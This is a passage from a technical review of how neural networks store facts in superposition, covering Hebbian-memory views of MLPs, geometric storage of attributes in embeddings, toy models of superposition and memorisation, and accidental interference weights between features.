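Dugan and colleagues asked how the arrangement of the value vectors affects the size of the MLP. Their measure, called decodability, looks for the output direction $u$ that best separates each value from its closest competitor, then takes the result for the worst-placed value:

$$D(V) = \min_i \, \max_{u} \, \min_{j \ne i} \frac{(v_i - v_j) \cdot u}{\|u\|\,\|v_i - v_j\|}.$$

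The best output for a value is not always the value itself. Suppose that $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (2, 0)$. An output equal to $v_1$ scores 1 for $v_1$ and 2 for $v_2$, so the network wrongly picks $v_2$. The output $(-1, 0)$ scores −1 for $v_1$ and −2 for $v_2$, so the network picks $v_1$. A network can therefore tell the two vectors apart perfectly, even though their cosine is 1, the largest possible.

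Dugan and colleagues found that decodability explained more than 97% of the variation in how large an MLP must be to store a set of facts, whether they built the MLP by formula or trained it by gradient descent. The largest cosine between any two value vectors explained about 44% of the variation for the built MLPs and about 10% for the trained ones. A high cosine is therefore poor evidence that a trained network will confuse two answers. However, the researchers produced the hard cases by stretching random vectors with a matrix, so decodability may not predict MLP size as well for a language model's vectors.

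Their experiments also suggest whitening the value vectors as a remedy. Whitening spreads the vectors equally in all directions, as Park and colleagues did with unembedding vectors. The MLP's last matrix can absorb this transformation, so it adds no parameters. For the least decodable values, whitening made the constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller.

### MLPs as Hebbian memories

An overlapping team, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, proved that any MLP is equivalent to a whitened Hebbian memory. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of neuron values for an input $x$ and let $B$ be the layer's last matrix, so that the output is $B\phi(x)$. Take $N$ example inputs $x_i$, with outputs $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$, and let $C$ be the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$. If $C$ is invertible, then for any input $z$,

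$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i\, \phi(x_i)^{\top} C^{-1} \phi(z) = B\,C\,C^{-1}\phi(z) = B\phi(z).$$

The left side is a Hebbian memory of the examples, with whitened neuron values in place of keys. The proof lets researchers analyse an MLP in terms of signal and crosstalk. It uses the MLP's own outputs as the values and works for any set of examples that makes $C$ invertible, so it does not establish that training stores facts one by one as a sum, although the paper's title might suggest this.

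Garcia and colleagues use this to build an MLP of the gated type found in many current language models, which multiplies two lists of neuron values entry by entry:

$$F(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx).$$

The matrices $A$ and $G$ are random, and $B$ comes from applying the Hebbian rule to the resulting neuron values. The layer then behaves approximately like the memory above with $q = 2$. For random keys and values, the right answer beats every competitor by at least

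$$1 - c\,\sqrt{\frac{N \log N}{md}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. This margin is positive when $md$ exceeds a fixed multiple of $N \log N$, so the construction achieves the best possible growth rate.

For vectors that are not random, they replace the single measure of decodability with four. Key crowding measures how much the stored keys overlap after the layer has transformed them, and value crowding does the same for the answers. Alignment measures whether the facts that a question activates by mistake are also the ones whose answers are easy to confuse with the right one. Signal strength measures how strongly the right answer comes through. The number of parameters needed grows with the square of

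$$\frac{\text{key crowding} \times \text{value crowding} \times \text{alignment}}{\text{signal strength}}.$$

The alignment measure shows why overlapping keys need not cause errors. Anna's key can overlap with Ann's without harm if Anna's favourite colour pushes the output away from every competitor of red. Across sets of keys and values with different amounts of crowding, the theory explained at least 95% of the variation in the smallest margin.

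Even an improved version of the construction, which fits its matrices to the facts by least squares, needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent to store the same facts. The earlier construction of Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the improved version. The theory therefore explains how fast the storage capacity of trained MLPs grows, but not all of their efficiency.

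Garcia and colleagues also placed a trained MLP inside a one-layer transformer, whose attention layer had to find a key among irrelevant tokens and pass it to the MLP. The key arrived slightly distorted, and the distortion grew with the number of irrelevant tokens. An MLP that gave the correct output for every exact key could still fail if its margins were small. Accuracy was high only when the smallest margin was well above zero, so a memory that must work inside a transformer has to store fewer facts than its theoretical limit.

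### Similar items with similar keys

Most of these theorems assume random keys, but trained networks tend to give similar items similar vectors. In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) argue that this makes reliable storage by superposition impossible, a problem they call the Orthogonality Constraint. They wrote invented facts in the form "What is the [attribute] of [entity]?" and used a small sentence-embedding model to turn the text into vectors of 384 numbers. They then stored the facts with the Hebbian rule, weakening older facts by 1% each time they added a new one, and tried to retrieve every fact. The average cosine between the stored keys, which they call semantic density, was about 0.7.

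| Facts stored | Average cosine | Recall | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 40% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 20% | 2 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 5% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 4% | 2 |
| 75 | 0.71 | 1.3% | 1 |

For random vectors of this length, the Hebbian rule should store about 2,400 facts. When Zahn and colleagues varied the wording of the facts, recall fell to 50% at around 20 facts when the average cosine was 0.34, and at five or fewer when it was above 0.6. Recall also fell sharply with measurements of wines, where sentences about the same property had an average cosine of 0.96. It was 13.3% with 10 facts and 0.02% with 10,000.

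The last column of the table helps to explain the failure. However many facts the memory stored, it recalled only one or two, as it would if it gave nearly the same answer to every question. The crosstalk formula predicts this. If every two keys have the same cosine $c$, then

$$W k_j = (1-c)\,v_j + c\sum_{i} v_i.$$

The second term does not depend on the question. With 75 facts and $c = 0.7$, the output is 0.3 times the right value plus 0.7 times the sum of all 75 values. The value closest to that sum can then be the answer to almost every question.

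Zahn and colleagues conclude that the problem is geometric and that no increase in model capacity could solve it. Their experiments don't support a claim that strong. Seventy-five different sentence vectors in 384 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so some matrix maps each of the 75 stored keys exactly to its value. Even a change to the Hebbian rule as simple as subtracting the average key from every key should help, because it leaves nearly orthogonal vectors if all the cosines between keys are equal.

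Giorlandino and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that similarity alone limits capacity. If random keys spread much further in some directions than in others, many of them overlap strongly. But as long as the keys still vary in every direction, the best matrix, unlike the Hebbian rule, can correct for the uneven spread, so its limit stays at $N \ln N/d^2 = 1/2$.

A memory is more sensitive to noise when its keys are similar. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.96 are only 0.28 apart, compared with 1.41 for orthogonal vectors. A matrix that separates them must magnify this small difference, and it also magnifies any error in the key. Garcia and colleagues found that keys from an attention layer are distorted, so this could be a serious problem in a real transformer.

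Zahn and colleagues limit their claim to facts that a system writes into a shared memory while it is in use, and accept that slow pretraining can store many facts. This restriction is sensible because gradient descent can keep adjusting the weights until crosstalk no longer causes errors, while the Hebbian rule writes each fact once without accounting for the others. Their templates may also exaggerate how alike ordinary facts are, since the average cosine was only about 0.10 in a set of 16,309 facts they took from Wikipedia.

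### From random vectors to real models

The theorems about random vectors are most useful for judging whether a network has enough capacity to store its facts. A single matrix can hold so many facts that when a large model confuses two items, it has probably not run out of nearly orthogonal directions. The confusion more likely comes from how the model learned the facts or from how similar the keys are.

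Theorems of this kind cannot predict which items a particular model will confuse. Random crosstalk links items regardless of meaning. When keys reflect meaning, crosstalk is strongest between similar items, so it would better explain why a model confuses Lyon with Marseille than why it links a taste for yellow to a job. The colour example is an exception, because two similar keys combined to produce the answer for a third, unrelated key.

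The theorems also treat the item vectors as fixed. Nichani and colleagues defend this by noting that the whole network shares these vectors, so they cannot be rearranged to suit one layer. But training changes the vectors along with the weights, and a network can store a fact in an item's own vector instead of in a matrix between two items. A capacity formula for a matrix with fixed keys and values does not cover facts stored this way.

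## Theory and experiments on storing facts in an item's own vector

In geometric storage, the vector for Paris already contains a component for France, and later layers only have to extract it. The weights in those layers could then be the same regardless of which facts are stored.

### Finding paths in a memorised graph

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found evidence of geometric storage by training transformers to memorise a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In their graph, many separate paths of equal length branch out from one root. Some training examples teach the model to output a neighbour of a given node, and together these cover every edge. Others give the last node of a path, its leaf, and teach the model to output the whole path from the root. The researchers include path examples for only some leaves and test the model on the rest.

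The first step away from the root is the hardest to find, because it depends on which path leads to the leaf. A model that stored each edge separately would have to look up the leaf's neighbour, then that node's neighbour, and so on. The researchers trained some models on the first step alone, so training did not reward the intermediate lookups. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, models trained on 75% of the paths still found the first step for unseen leaves with up to 100% accuracy. The researchers had reason to expect failure, because the number of possible chains of lookups grows exponentially with the length of the path, and a nearly correct chain scores no better than a wrong one.

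In the models' embeddings, each leaf's vector lay closer to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths, so one comparison could replace the whole chain of lookups. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the models failed.

### Why the result is hard to explain

The same arrangement appeared when the models trained only on edges, so the path questions did not cause it. The models could have stored the edges in a matrix instead, as networks with frozen embeddings did on small graphs. In wide networks, storing the edges in a matrix took about two steps of gradient descent, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. The geometric arrangement is not much more compact either, since for graphs with few edges the matrix is at most twice as complex. Gap-filling is also not an obvious explanation, because the edge examples leave no gaps to fill.

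Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly answer this with a simpler network that has only an embedding table, used for both input and output. Its vectors lined up with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph's edges. Leading eigenvectors describe a graph's broad structure, while weaker ones add local detail.

A tiny graph shows how losing that detail can create a link. Suppose that Ann and Omar each have an edge to Paris but none to each other. With rows and columns in the order Ann, Paris, Omar, the table of edges and its approximation by the leading eigenvector alone are

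$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.50 & 0.35 \\ 0.50 & 0.71 & 0.50 \\ 0.35 & 0.50 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score between Ann and Omar rises from 0 to 0.35, although they never occurred together. The discarded eigenvector, which gives Ann and Omar the same sign and Paris the opposite one, would subtract 0.35 and bring the score back to 0. Some of the deeper models learned directions of this kind, which placed direct neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. A low cosine therefore does not rule out a stored link, just as in an associative memory.

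Deeper networks can use both kinds of storage, and researchers don't yet know why these networks tend to use the geometric one. The experiments used abstract symbols and fairly small models, so they don't show that language models store ordinary facts this way.

### Building an item's vector from its attributes

The edges in that graph all represent one kind of relation, whereas facts about people involve many. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) considers $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, such as "born in" and "lives in". Each relation is a random bijection, which gives every subject a different attribute. All the relations use the same $N$ attributes, so Paris can be Ann's birthplace and Omar's home.

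They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer all $NR$ questions with vectors of length

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

and an MLP whose width is of order $R \log N$. Each attribute has a code of $6\log_2 N$ entries, all $+1$ or $-1$. A subject's vector strings together the codes of its $R$ attributes, one block per relation, and leaves the last entry free for the number of the relation in the question. The codes don't even have to be nearly orthogonal. The proof allows cosines of up to 0.75 between them, because the network recovers the right code exactly.

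Here is a small version with two people, two relations and codes of length two:

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) |
| Cairo | (1, −1) |
| Ann, born in Paris, lives in Cairo | (1, 1, 1, −1, 0) |
| Omar, born in Cairo, lives in Paris | (1, −1, 1, 1, 0) |
| "born in" | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| "lives in" | (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) |

To answer where Ann lives, the attention layer adds the vectors for "Ann" and "lives in", which gives $(1, 1, 1, -1, 2)$. The MLP then acts as a selector. For each block $\ell$, it compares the block's number with the number $j$ of the relation in the question:

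$$f_\ell(j) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell - j) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(j - \ell).$$

This is 0 for the block that the question asks about and at least 2 for every other block. The MLP uses it to transform each entry $v$ of the block into

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v - f_\ell) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-v - f_\ell).$$

When $f_\ell = 0$, the result is $v$ itself. Because $v$ is always 1 or −1, both ReLUs receive negative numbers when $f_\ell \ge 2$, and the result is 0. Ann's birthplace block therefore becomes $(0, 0)$, while her home block stays $(1, -1)$. Adding the blocks gives $(1, -1)$, the code for Cairo.

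The selector's weights contain nothing about Ann or Omar, so adding a third person would require only a new vector. But this does not compress the facts. The embedding table has $N$ vectors with about $6R\log_2 N$ entries each, so its size grows as $NR\log N$, the same rate as the minimum size for storing random facts derived from counting arguments. The network does save computation, since looking up one row of a table takes far fewer operations than running a very wide MLP.

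### Questions that chain several facts

Answering "Who is the mother of the wife of Omar?" takes two steps, or hops. Ravfogel and colleagues compare three ways to answer a question with $k$ hops. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

| Method | Layers | Vector length | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each hop in the MLP | $k$ | $k + \log N + \log R$ | $NR$ |
| Store every final answer in the subject's vector | $k$ | $R^k \log N + k$ | $R^k \log N$ |
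| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | $R\log N + k$ | $R \log N$ |

The last method is chain of thought. Once the model has written the name of Omar's wife, it can look up her mother in the wife's own vector. Without that step, Omar's vector would have to include facts about his wife, his wife's mother and everyone else within $k$ hops. With 16 relations and four hops, that is 65,536 answers per person. A counting argument shows that a model without chain of thought needs either much larger vectors or many more other weights, although the bound is loose between these two extremes.

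In an experiment with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models using chain of thought were nearly perfectly accurate even with 16 relations and four hops. Without it, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations increased. The chain-of-thought models had an advantage because their training examples included the correct intermediate answers.

These requirements are consistent with the path-finding results, where models traced as many as ten edges without writing out any steps. Each leaf has only one route to the root, which corresponds to $R = 1$, so the number of final answers to store, $R^k$, stays at 1 however long the path is.

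### Testing the selector in trained networks

The theorem shows that such a network exists but doesn't show that training finds it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise all 16 relations, far fewer than the 1,153 in the theorem. With embeddings frozen at random values, the networks needed 512 dimensions.

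They also varied the number of subjects, $N$, from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, and found the smallest vector length that gave 95% accuracy. This length grew in proportion to $\log N$ for learned embeddings, as predicted. For frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to $N$ if the MLP's width stayed fixed, and to $\sqrt{N}$ if the MLP widened along with the vectors.

To look for attributes in the learned vectors, they fitted one linear map per relation from subjects' vectors to attributes' vectors, then tested it on other subjects. The maps were almost always right when the network had enough dimensions, but did no better than chance on frozen random embeddings. Chance performance was inevitable there because random vectors contain no facts, but it confirms that the structure found in the learned vectors was not produced by fitting the maps.

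In the next experiment, the researchers made the smallest change to a subject's vector that, according to the linear map, would replace one attribute, such as changing Ann's home from Cairo to Paris. The network usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several versions of each intervention and reported the best.

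The strongest evidence for a selector comes from giving a trained network new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the MLP, drew new random bijections, and used the linear maps to calculate a vector encoding each subject's new attributes. With no further training, the network answered many of the new questions correctly. An MLP that had stored the original facts should have scored at chance, and networks trained with frozen embeddings did score near chance. The transfer was imperfect, but it is hard to explain unless the MLP had learned a procedure that works for any set of facts.

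### Errors when there are too few dimensions

Geometric storage also predicts which mistakes a network should make when its vectors are too short. The attributes of one subject must then share dimensions, and the selector can no longer separate them cleanly. Ravfogel and colleagues classified the errors of networks with 16 relations:

| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors giving the subject's attribute for another relation | Errors giving a nearby subject's attribute |
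|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Random guessing | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% |

In most of their errors, the networks with learned embeddings give a different fact about the same subject, such as Ann's birthplace when asked where she lives. At 48 dimensions, they confuse neighbouring subjects about 11 times as often as expected by chance, but this accounts for few of the errors.

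This might explain the link between liking yellow and driving a school bus. If the vector for "yellow" includes a component for things of that colour, an imperfect selector could fail to filter out "school bus" when the question is about a job. Ravfogel and colleagues leave the study of such errors in pretrained models to future work, so this explanation is a guess.

### Shared attributes and false links

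In geometric storage, two items overlap when they share attributes. If the attributes' codes are nearly orthogonal, two subjects that share $m$ of their $R$ attributes have a cosine of about

$$\cos(a, b) \approx \frac{m}{R}.$$

If Omar had been born in Paris like Ann, his vector would be $(1, 1, 1, 1, 0)$ and its cosine with hers would be 0.5. This overlap comes from the facts, so it should recur in every model that learns them. The formula follows from the construction, but the experiments with random bijections cannot test it, because no two subjects share an attribute for the same relation.

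Such an overlap becomes a spurious association when a model infers more from it than the shared facts support. For example, it might infer that Omar has the same job as Ann because they share a birthplace. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how such an error can arise during training. Their network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and learns broad distinctions before fine ones. Only the canary can fly, so the average over all four items gives the salmon a score of 1/4 for flying. The distinction between animals and plants raises this to 1/2, because one of the two animals flies. The score falls back to zero only when the network learns to separate birds from fish.

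This happens in a network with two weight matrices in a row. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network with a single matrix never goes through such a stage, because every property moves steadily towards its correct value. The error in their example is temporary because the training data include the fact that salmon don't fly. Without that fact, no training example would correct the inference.

### Pretrained models and names with several tokens

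Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for readable attributes in five pretrained language models. They fitted a linear map from the hidden state at a name's last token to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They scored the map by the average of one divided by the rank of the right token, so a score of 1 means the right token always came first. For people, the best layer scored 0.69 on average and the embedding layer 0.44. For films, the best layer scored 0.44.

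On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, the right token came first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. However, a name can be a clue to someone's language or country, so the map could be relying on such clues even when tested on new names. In the smallest model in this test, Llama 3.2 1B, the map was right for 85% of languages but only 30% of birthplaces, which would fit partial reliance on these clues. The researchers did not test whether the pretrained models use these directions to answer questions.

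Linear methods recover some kinds of facts poorly. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that no linear method matched more than 6% of the answers that the language model GPT-J gave about companies' chief executives, although the model could name 69 of them correctly. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that a linear map matched OLMo-3-7B's answers for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers.

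They could predict much of this variation from how highly the model ranked each relation's answers as continuations of "[name] is known for". Relations with highly ranked answers tended to be easy to decode linearly, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that both kinds of storage operate in the same model. In their account, early and middle layers look up facts about an item and add them to its hidden state, and later layers then select from these facts. If so, the frozen-MLP result would apply to the selection but not to the lookup.

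Names with several tokens are a problem for the simpler account, because "Barry Sobel" has no single learned vector in which to store facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on sentences about real people, companies and other things. When each word was a separate token, a linear map from the transformer's embeddings gave the right answer 71% of the time. In a similar experiment with one token for each whole name, the figure was over 97%.

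The training text also affects where a model stores facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When the text described each person only once, in a fixed order, the models memorised it but spread the facts over the other words in the biography. Fine-tuning these models on questions about half of the people then barely helped them answer questions about the rest. When the training text included reworded and reordered biographies, the facts became almost linearly readable from the vector at the person's name.

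A model can also attach facts to the wrong item. For the actor Barry Sobel, the readout by Rohweder and colleagues ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among its top five words, which they attribute to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The surname alone might suggest some of those words, so a star in the constellation Cancer, catalogued as "rho01 Cnc", is a clearer case. Its strongest associations included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control, which has only those letters in common with the star.

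## Small networks trained to share dimensions

Researchers can rarely tell whether a link inside a language model is accidental, because they don't have a full list of the features the model represents. In a small network trained on artificial data, they choose the features, so they can compare what the network learned with what it should have learned. Much of this work uses a network from *Toy Models of Superposition*.

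### The ReLU toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W$, then reconstructs it with the transpose of $W$, a bias $b$ and a ReLU:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the vector for feature $i$. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

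Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if most features are active most of the time, but it starts to use superposition as the features become sparser. Shi and colleagues explain why using an example with two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently present, with value 1, with probability $p$. If the network drops one of them, its expected squared error is $p$. If it gives them opposite directions, it makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel and it outputs zero for each. The expected error is then $2p^2$, which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half, and 50 times lower at $p = 0.01$.

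With five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the vectors form a regular pentagon. Every feature has two neighbours at 72° and two more distant features at 144°. For vectors of length one, the overlaps are

$$\cos 72^\circ = 0.31, \qquad \cos 144^\circ = -0.81.$$

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the two negative signals, but both neighbours still get a false activation of 0.31. A negative bias can reduce it. To keep the active feature's own output at 1, the network must then make its vectors slightly longer:

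| Bias | Squared length of each vector | Output for a feature with value 1 | False output for each neighbour | Output for a feature with value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| −0.10 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| −0.45 | 1.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |

The strongest negative bias removes the false activations but makes weakly active features look much weaker than they are. Training produces a slight negative bias as a compromise between these two errors.

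The bias cannot prevent errors when several features are active. Suppose that two features 144° apart both have the value 1, and the bias is −0.45. The two features partly cancel each other, enough that the network outputs zero for both, and it outputs 0.45 for the absent feature between them. A given pair occurs together in only one input out of 400, so training does little to prevent these errors.

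*Toy Models of Superposition* also measures what share of a dimension each feature has:

$$D_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature's share of a dimension is 1 if it is at right angles to all others, 1/2 if it belongs to an opposite pair and 2/5 if it is a corner of a pentagon. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at these and a few other fractions. The features formed small groups, such as pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, each at right angles to the others. At a given sparsity, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows far faster, so these networks used only a small fraction of the directions available.

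The exact shapes may be specific to this model, as the researchers suspected. Shi and colleagues describe a related model, trained with a different objective, in which the features form one large group instead.

### Training examples stored as directions

In those experiments, the network saw unlimited new data, so it could learn only general features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained it on a fixed set of $T$ examples instead. They used 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999, so an example had about ten active features, and two examples rarely had any in common. They also scaled every example to length one.

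In networks trained on small datasets, the hidden vectors $h_i = Wx_i$ of the training examples formed a regular polygon, called a $T$-gon, with one corner for each of the $T$ examples. The feature vectors formed a disorderly scatter. The networks had given a direction to each example rather than to each feature. Each example is in effect an item with about ten attributes, and the network can recover all of these attributes from that one direction.

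We can work out how two dimensions hold so many examples. If no two examples share a feature, the network can use the matrix

$$W = \sum_i h_i x_i^{\top},$$

which is the Hebbian rule, with the examples as keys and the corners of the polygon as values. Suppose that every $h_i$ has length $r$, and take a feature that has the value $v$ in example $j$ and is absent from all the others. When the input is example $i$, the output for this feature is

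$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v r^2 \cos\theta_{ij} + b),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two corners. The output should be $v$ when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Both conditions hold if

$$r^2 = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(360^\circ/T)}, \qquad b = -v(r^2 - 1).$$

For five examples, this gives the squared length of 1.45 found for the pentagon. The length $r$ is about 6.8 for 30 examples and 22.5 for 100. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could therefore store any number of such examples by using longer vectors and more negative biases. However, Henighan and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the vectors were longest at around 30 examples.

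The researchers also measured each example's share of a dimension, using the hidden vectors $h_i$ instead of the feature vectors $W_i$, to follow the change from stored examples to stored features. When the hidden vectors form a regular polygon, each share equals $m/T$, or $2/T$ here, and the shares measured with small datasets matched that value. With large datasets, the examples' shares were tiny, while five features had large shares and formed a pentagon. The network largely ignored the other 9,995 features. At intermediate sizes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern.

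The loss on new examples rose at these intermediate sizes before it fell, a pattern known as double descent. The researchers averaged over four random datasets at each size to check that the pattern wasn't due to chance. The rise also appeared in networks with more hidden dimensions. Weaker weight decay or longer training made it larger, while very strong weight decay removed it.

Two outside researchers replicated the work in comments published with the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but his networks left the polygon stage at about 100 examples instead of 700 and learned general features at 20,000 instead of 5,000. His highest test loss was about 5,000, compared with 1.01 in the original. A network that always output zeros would have a loss of 1, because every input has length one. The original networks therefore did only slightly worse than that on new examples, while some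 of Jermyn's produced enormous wrong outputs. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and made each ten times as likely to be active. He found the same polygons and double descent, but the transition came at datasets one tenth the size.

Jermyn then asked what determines when a network switches to general features. The results better fitted the explanation that a network must see each feature several times, in different combinations, to tell the features apart. Networks trained at very different levels of sparsity switched once each feature had appeared about ten times, although the match was less clean with more hidden dimensions. The other explanation was that weight decay eventually stops the vectors from growing long enough to separate the examples, but stronger weight decay made no difference to when the switch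 happened.

He also repeated some examples within a large dataset. Among 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times replaced a general feature in the pentagon. When he repeated more than five examples, five of them replaced all the general features.

A rough argument predicts how many copies $R$ are enough. Let $A$ be the typical size of an active feature. A feature appears in about $T(1-S)$ examples, so learning it improves the total loss by about $AT(1-S)$. An example contains about $n(1-S)$ active features, so memorising one that appears $R$ times improves the loss by about $RnA(1-S)$. Memorising is the better choice when

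$$R > \frac{T}{n},$$

apart from a constant factor. In the experiments, the boundary was close to $0.4\,T/n$ for large datasets, although smaller ones needed more copies than the argument suggests. An example's share of the data therefore matters more than its number of copies.

This is the clearest demonstration that a network can store individual items as directions, but the researchers designed the task to make the effect as strong as possible. Examples of real data share many features and are far from orthogonal. In a first test on more realistic data, co-author Chris Olah trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Because a real example probably activates some general features too, he measured each example's share along the direction where that share was largest. Most examples scored about the same, but a few strange-looking digits scored almost 100 times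 as high. The network may have memorised them, though Olah called the evidence far from conclusive.

### Real and accidental connections

The matrix $U = W^{\top}W$ can also be read as a table of connections. Entry $U_{ij}$ is the amount that input feature $j$ adds to output feature $i$. The task is to copy the input, so only the diagonal entries, which connect each feature to itself, are useful. The others are nonzero because the features share dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights.

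One experiment used a network with 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions. The network was trained twice with different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sampled data, and each connection's strength in one run was plotted against its strength in the other. The real connections were strongly positive in both runs, while the strengths of the accidental ones were independent between runs. After longer training, the real connections agreed perfectly, and the accidental ones formed more of a pattern but still didn't agree.

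In this network, a simple cut-off would also separate the two groups. Real connections have a strength near 1, whereas the overlap between random directions in 20 dimensions is typically only about 0.22. To show why a cut-off often fails, the researchers replaced the copying task with a more complicated one:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v).$$

Here $A$ is a table of real connections, most of them zero and the rest random numbers between 0 and 1, and $v$ is a constant. The network represented 128 features in 16 dimensions, using separate matrices to compress and reconstruct them. This time, the real and accidental connections overlapped in size.

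A rough calculation shows how accidental connections can outnumber real ones. The features fall into eight blocks of 16, and about 10% of the possible connections within each block are real, or about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections overall. Random directions in 16 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.25. If we keep only connections stronger than that, we lose about a quarter of the real ones. If accidental connections are as large as random overlaps, we also keep about 2,600 of them, or about 17 for every real one that remains. Training can do better than random directions, but a real connection with a strength of 0.1 will still look like noise.

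Olah and colleagues therefore propose judging a connection by how the loss changes when they remove it. In the harder network, they counted a connection as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. This test takes too much computation for large models, so they also tried scores that need less, such as one based on how often a connection has an effect. These scores were better for keeping the most important connections than for keeping every real one.

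Removing connections one at a time can miss how they interact. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) repeats the experiment with the 128-feature network but removes all the low-ranked connections together. Its learned ranking also sorted the accidental connections by how helpful they were. Removing the worst of them gave a lower loss than the full network had, so some were measurably harmful. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that connection size is also a poor guide in a small trained language model.

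Correlations in the data can give two networks the same overlaps, so agreement between the networks does not prove that a connection is useful. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that networks tend to place correlated features at right angles, or close together if there are too few dimensions for that. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions.

Olah and colleagues saw the same tendency in a network with two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. Connections between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. The strongest overlaps can therefore be between unrelated things. These overlaps cause no errors in training, but a new input that combines features from both sets could cause them. The toy model's ReLU would hide many of the negative overlaps, but the softmax at the end of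 a language model has no such cut-off, so a negative overlap could still lower the score of an unrelated word.

An attacker can also exploit accidental connections. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that as superposition formed, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. Olah and colleagues call their own note preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims. They also deliberately undertrained the main network because its connections then looked more like those in a real language model.

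### When interference helps

Interference can also help a network that stores correlated features. Suppose that two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for both. If each has the vector $1/\sqrt{2}$, every overlap is 1/2. When both words are present, the output for each is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.$$

Half of the network's output for each word comes from the word itself and half from its partner. But if only one of them appears, the network outputs 1/2 for both, and the output for the absent partner is a false activation.

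*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests this idea on real text. The researchers split Wikipedia articles into passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. They then trained the ReLU toy model to compress and reconstruct these lists. In the network's output for word $i$, they separate the signal from the interference:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

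If words occurred independently, the sum of other words' contributions to a word's reconstruction would be noise. But in real text, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the overlap between their vectors helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". When a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, which prevents a false activation.

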